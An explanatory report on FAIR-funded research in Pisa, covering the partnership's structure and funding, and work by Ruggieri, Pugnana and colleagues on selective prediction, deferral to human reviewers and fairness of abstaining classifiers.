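Marchiori Manerba works on fairness and explanation in language technology, including software that detects abusive language. Her *CV* (2025) dates her doctorate from November 2021 to July 2025 and names Riccardo Guidotti and Ruggieri as her supervisors. The XAI project paid for her place. She took a NoBIAS course on bias in 2022 and taught data analysis on FINDHR's training course in 2024. From November 2024 she held a research fellowship in Pisa's computer science department, on a project about interpretable models. *Social Bias Probing* (2023), written with colleagues during her doctorate, presents SoFA, a dataset for testing language models for social bias. It combines stereotypes with the names of different social groups. The researchers measure each sentence's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns the wording a high probability. If the same stereotype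 gets very different scores depending on the group it mentions, that is a sign of bias in the model.

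## FAIR and Ruggieri's work packages

FAIR, short for Future Artificial Intelligence Research, had a grant almost 29 times the size of NoBIAS's. The National Research Council proposed the partnership in response to a call that Italy's Ministry of Universities and Research (MUR) issued in March 2022. The hub, a non-profit foundation at the Council's research campus in Pisa, distributes the ministry's money to the spokes and accounts for how they spend it. Five of the ten spokes are in the north of the country, two in the centre and three in the south, according to Research Italy's *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership*. Each has its own theme, such as AI that handles noisy data or AI that uses less energy.

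Seven "transversal projects" cut across the spokes. Specialists in law, ethics and philosophy lead the one on trustworthy AI, to which six spokes contribute. Others cover computer vision and language, the limits of a machine's autonomy, and the mathematics of why machine learning works. FAIR also holds open calls through which outside organisations, such as start-ups and small companies, can win money to build pilot services.

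MUR's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research* puts FAIR's total cost at €122.0 million, of which the ministry's grant covers €114.5 million. The open calls account for €45.4 million, about 40% of the grant. The Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento that leads Spoke 2, reported €10 million over three years for that spoke (FBK, 2023). FAIR started on 2 January 2023 and was due to end on 31 December 2025. At launch it had 350 researchers and planned to recruit 150 more on temporary contracts, along with 100 doctoral students.

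FAIR has 25 or 27 partners, depending on the source. KDD Lab's *Future Artificial Intelligence Research* lists 25: 14 universities, four research institutions and seven companies, including the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The ministry's list adds the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia and CINI, a national consortium for university computer science. According to the Nexa Center at the Polytechnic of Turin, CINI's AI laboratory worked with the National Research Council on the proposal. Neither of the two extra partners belongs to a spoke, even in the ministry's own breakdown, which predates the formal award of the grant. They may have supported the proposal without doing any of the research, but none of these sources explains the difference.

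### Spoke 1 and Ruggieri's role

The University of Pisa leads Spoke 1, "Human-centered AI", with the Scuola Normale Superiore and the National Research Council as its partners. Pedreschi coordinates it. By human-centred, the spoke means AI that works with people and amplifies their intelligence instead of replacing it, while taking social, ethical and legal considerations into account. KDD Lab's *First FAIR Workshop on Human-centered Artificial Intelligence* gives the programme of a two-day meeting in Pisa in February 2024, with sessions on six themes:

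- explainable AI
- "System 1 and System 2" machine learning and reasoning
- lifelong learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data
- large systems made up of people and AI
- decentralised, cooperative learning
- methods for designing trustworthy AI

Ruggieri's University of Pisa profile lists him as leader of two of the spoke's work packages from 2023 to 2025. WP1.2 covered the second theme on the list, and WP1.7 covered empirical studies and pilots.

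Ruggieri seems to have shared the leadership of WP1.2 with Umberto Straccia of the National Research Council. The two presented the package together at the First FAIR Workshop on Human-Centered AI, but only Straccia appears in the workshop's *Round table of WP leaders*. Each of the other themes also had two presenters, and for two of them both presenters joined the round table as leaders. This suggests that each package had two leaders, though the programme does not describe how Ruggieri and Straccia divided the work.

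### System 1 and System 2

The terms System 1 and System 2 come from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman popularised them as names for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning. AI researchers use System 1 as an analogy for models that learn patterns from data and System 2 for programs that reason with explicit rules and logic. The organisers of the KLR workshop on knowledge and logical reasoning at ICML 2023 gave the usual reason for combining the two, which is that learned models are quick and accurate but hard to understand and poor at abstraction, while symbolic reasoning has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

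The First FAIR Workshop on Human-Centered AI lists two examples under WP1.2. REASONX applies logical constraints to a learned decision tree. PN-OWL learns rules from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and how they relate. These rules can hold to a degree instead of being simply true or false. The package was broader than its title, with posters that also covered bias in decision trees and the mathematics of neural networks.

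One of those posters, by Ruggieri's doctoral student Andrea Pugnana, was about selective prediction, which lets a model abstain on cases where it is likely to be wrong. This loosely fits the System 1 and System 2 idea, because a fast model handles routine cases and leaves doubtful ones for slower consideration, often by a person.

### How selective prediction works

A selective model gives each case a confidence score and abstains if the score falls below a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

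coverage = cases the model decides ÷ all cases

error on accepted cases = the model's wrong decisions ÷ cases the model decides

Coverage is φ(g) = E[g(X)], and the error is R(h,g) = E[l(h(X),Y) × g(X)] ÷ φ(g). Here h is the model, X the information about a case and Y the correct answer. The function g is 1 if the model decides and 0 if it abstains, l is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases.

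Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and a model would misjudge 100 of them. The bank has enough staff to examine 200 applications, so it sets the coverage at 80%. These figures are invented:

| | Applicants | Model's mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Model abstains | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Abstaining halves the error rate on the applications that the model decides. To find the threshold, the bank scores a separate set of past applications and picks the value that 20% of them fall below. New applicants will differ a little from the old ones, so actual coverage may be slightly above or below 80%. The bank could also fix the highest error rate it will accept and then look for the greatest coverage that meets it. It could then work out how many staff it needs.

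### Pugnana's thesis and the benchmark

Pugnana, who also co-wrote *Can We Trust Fair-AI?*, defended his thesis at the Scuola Normale on 24 May 2024. Ruggieri and Francesca Chiaromonte supervised it. *Topics in Selective Prediction* (Pugnana, 2024) first develops ways to let any type of model abstain, both when choosing between categories and when predicting numbers.

Pugnana then turns to data in which one outcome is rare. If only 5% of borrowers default, a model that approves everyone is 95% accurate but identifies no defaulters. He therefore uses the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which reflects how well a model ranks defaulters above non-defaulters by risk. His method estimates a lower and an upper bound, and the model abstains when an applicant's risk score falls between them. A working credit-scoring system uses the method to rate the uncertainty of each score.

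The third part of the thesis compares existing methods. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), including Ruggieri, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables. Earlier comparisons had used at most seven methods and ten datasets. For each dataset, the team trained the models on 60% of the records, used 20% for tuning and setting thresholds, and tested them on the remaining 20%. They tried seven levels of coverage from 70% to 99% and resampled the test records 100 times to see how much the results varied.

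The method that ranked first at every level trains ten neural networks and averages their confidence, but its lead over many of the others was not statistically significant. The leading group contained between 8 and 14 methods, depending on the coverage and the type of task. On tasks with two possible answers, a single network that used its own confidence did just as well. At 70% coverage, it made 36.3% as many errors as a model that always guesses the most common answer, compared with 36.5% for the ten networks. The ten networks also take about ten times as long to train. The newer, more elaborate methods therefore offer less advantage than their inventors had suggested.

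Pugnana and colleagues also tested the image models on pictures of random dots, on which a good method should always abstain. No method did so on every dataset, and even the one that abstained most often accepted 22% of the pictures on average. A model's confidence is therefore a poor safeguard against data unlike anything in its training.

The other result was that most methods abstained disproportionately on the rarer outcome in the seven datasets where it made up at most a quarter of cases. At 70% coverage, its share among accepted cases fell to less than half its share in the data for 11 of the 18 methods. Suppose 100 of 1,000 borrowers will default and the model decides 700 cases. If defaulters make up 5% of those cases instead of 10%, the model decides only 35 defaulters' cases and passes the other 65 to staff, along with those of 235 good borrowers. Staff might come to see an abstention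 as a sign of a bad applicant, although most of the applicants they see would repay. Only the two methods based on Pugnana's work on AUC avoided the imbalance.

The benchmark used one type of neural network for each dataset and included no text, audio or time series, so the rankings may not hold for other kinds of model or data.

### Judging whether deferral helps

Deferral (passing doubtful cases to people) can lower the model's error on the cases it accepts, but it improves the whole process only if people decide the deferred cases more accurately than the model would have. In the loan example, the model would have judged 140 of the 200 doubtful applications correctly. Deferral therefore helps if the bank's staff get 150 right, but makes the overall result worse if they get only 130 right.

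Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a question of cause and effect, much as a medical trial asks what would have happened without the drug. Alvarez and Ruggieri are among the authors. If the evaluator can run the model on the deferred cases too, the answer is a subtraction:

effect of deferral = human accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on the same cases

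With 150 correct decisions by staff, the effect is 75% − 70% = 5 percentage points. Overall accuracy rises by only 1 point, from 90% to 91%, because the bank defers only a fifth of the cases. Researchers usually report the overall figure, which understates the human's contribution to the cases they handle.

Sometimes the evaluator cannot see what the model would have decided, as when a company refuses to disclose those predictions to an outside auditor. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, a method economists apply to policies with a strict cut-off. Each case has a score for how strongly the system favours sending it to a human. Cases just above the cut-off go to the human and cases just below stay with the model, but they are otherwise nearly alike. If accuracy jumps from 74% just below the cut-off to 80% just above it, deferral adds about 6 percentage points.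 This estimate holds only for cases near the cut-off. It also assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at that point, which no test can confirm, although tests can disprove it.

The researchers tried the framework on seven deferral systems and five datasets, one artificial and the others containing everyday images, galaxies, online hate speech and chest X-rays. For each dataset they reported mainly on the most accurate system. On hate speech, human judgement added 1.9 points when people handled every case and 29.5 points when they handled only the 10% that the system ranked as most suitable for them. On X-rays, the largest gain was 20.9 points, with a fifth of the cases deferred. The model classified galaxies better than people did, and deferring 30% or less of them produced no statistically significant gain.

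The method for outside auditors worked less well. It found the expected pattern in the artificial data, but most of its estimates on real data were not significant, partly because few cases lie close to any cut-off. An auditor would need a lot of data or, preferably, access to the model.

### Who bears the cost of abstention

Abstention can help some groups much more than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that it can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups. It worked better with models that were already equally accurate for all groups.

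Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found the same problem when they used US data to predict who has a high income. Letting one model abstain on its least certain 20% of cases raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. But it became better at recognising high earners among white men and worse among the other groups. The share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners was 40 percentage points higher for black women than for white men, a wider gap than without abstention.

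Lenders and colleagues therefore built a system that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. Ruggieri was not an author, but the system relies on two techniques from his field. It uses discrimination discovery to find groups the model treats badly, then applies situation testing to the people in those groups. The system reduced the largest gap to 20 points, with an accuracy of 80%.

The system also gives the reviewer its reasons. In one example, it flagged low-income predictions for two black women in management, both in their thirties. A reviewer might let the first prediction stand, because many of the white men the system compared with that woman had more education and worked longer hours, but overturn the second, because the men in that comparison had the same education and hours as the woman. If a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the system reverses it without showing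 it to anyone, which is harder to defend. Lenders and colleagues had not yet tested whether the explanations help reviewers make fairer decisions.

Deferring to a human does not necessarily solve the problem either. In the X-ray data, Palomba and colleagues found that deferral improved accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients, while the gains for female patients were smaller and not statistically significant. Their conclusion that deferral benefits men but not women is too strong. A non-significant result does not rule out a real benefit, and showing that men gain more would require a direct test of the difference between the sexes.

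All three Pisa papers on abstention and deferral acknowledge funding from FAIR's Spoke 1. FINDHR also supported the benchmark, and TANGO, an EU project, supported the other two. Lenders and colleagues also list XAI and SoBigData's Italian branch.

### The pilots in WP1.7

Much less is public about Ruggieri's other work package, WP1.7. Judging by its title, it was meant to test human-centred AI in practice, but nobody seems to have published a list of its studies or pilots. The 2024 workshop had sessions on the other six packages but none on this one, perhaps because the project was only a year old. The workshop's programme included a round table with industry and a presentation of the open calls for companies. Either could have led to pilots, but the programme does not connect them to WP1.7. Pugnana's credit-scoring method is in practical use, but he does not attribute that to the package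 either.

### The end of the PNRR money

FAIR presented its results at a conference in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025. The preliminary programme from FAIR (2025) lists Pedreschi as chair of the session on explainable AI and includes a talk on a shared platform for explanation methods. FBK's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025) highlights Minerva, which it calls the first native Italian large language model, and a tool that predicts tourist flows in Trentino and recommends responses, such as more parking. FBK's Paolo Traverso, who leads Spoke 2, complained at the conference that Italy is "full of pilot projects" and reluctant to go further.

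By then the ministry had given the partnerships more time. The original rules required them to account for all their spending by 28 February 2026. MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1745 del 19 11 2025* (2025) allowed research, spending and reporting to continue until 30 April 2026, subject to any later change in the PNRR rules. In March 2026, FBK had received €17 million of the roughly €40 million due to it from all its PNRR projects, and it expected the rest in September or October, without cuts (FBK, 2026).

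The future of the foundations that manage these partnerships is less secure. *Le strutture nate con il PNRR cercano una exit strategy* (Fuggetta, 2026) reports that the foundations had begun asking universities and research centres for annual contributions to cover their running costs. The government has set aside a total of €300 million for 2027 and 2028, which 19 partnerships and national centres must share with some health projects. An equal split among the 19 would give each at most €7.9 million a year, about a fifth of what FAIR received annually under the PNRR.

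Fuggetta, who used to run an innovation centre funded mainly by contracts, argues that distributing money does not justify a permanent organisation. The hubs have few researchers of their own, and most research grants go to the universities. He would keep only the hubs that provide something their members could not, such as expensive shared equipment, and replace the others with simple agreements between universities. He does not discuss FAIR by name. FAIR's foundation can legally continue, since Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR* describes its purpose as covering both PNRR projects and "any subsequent funding".
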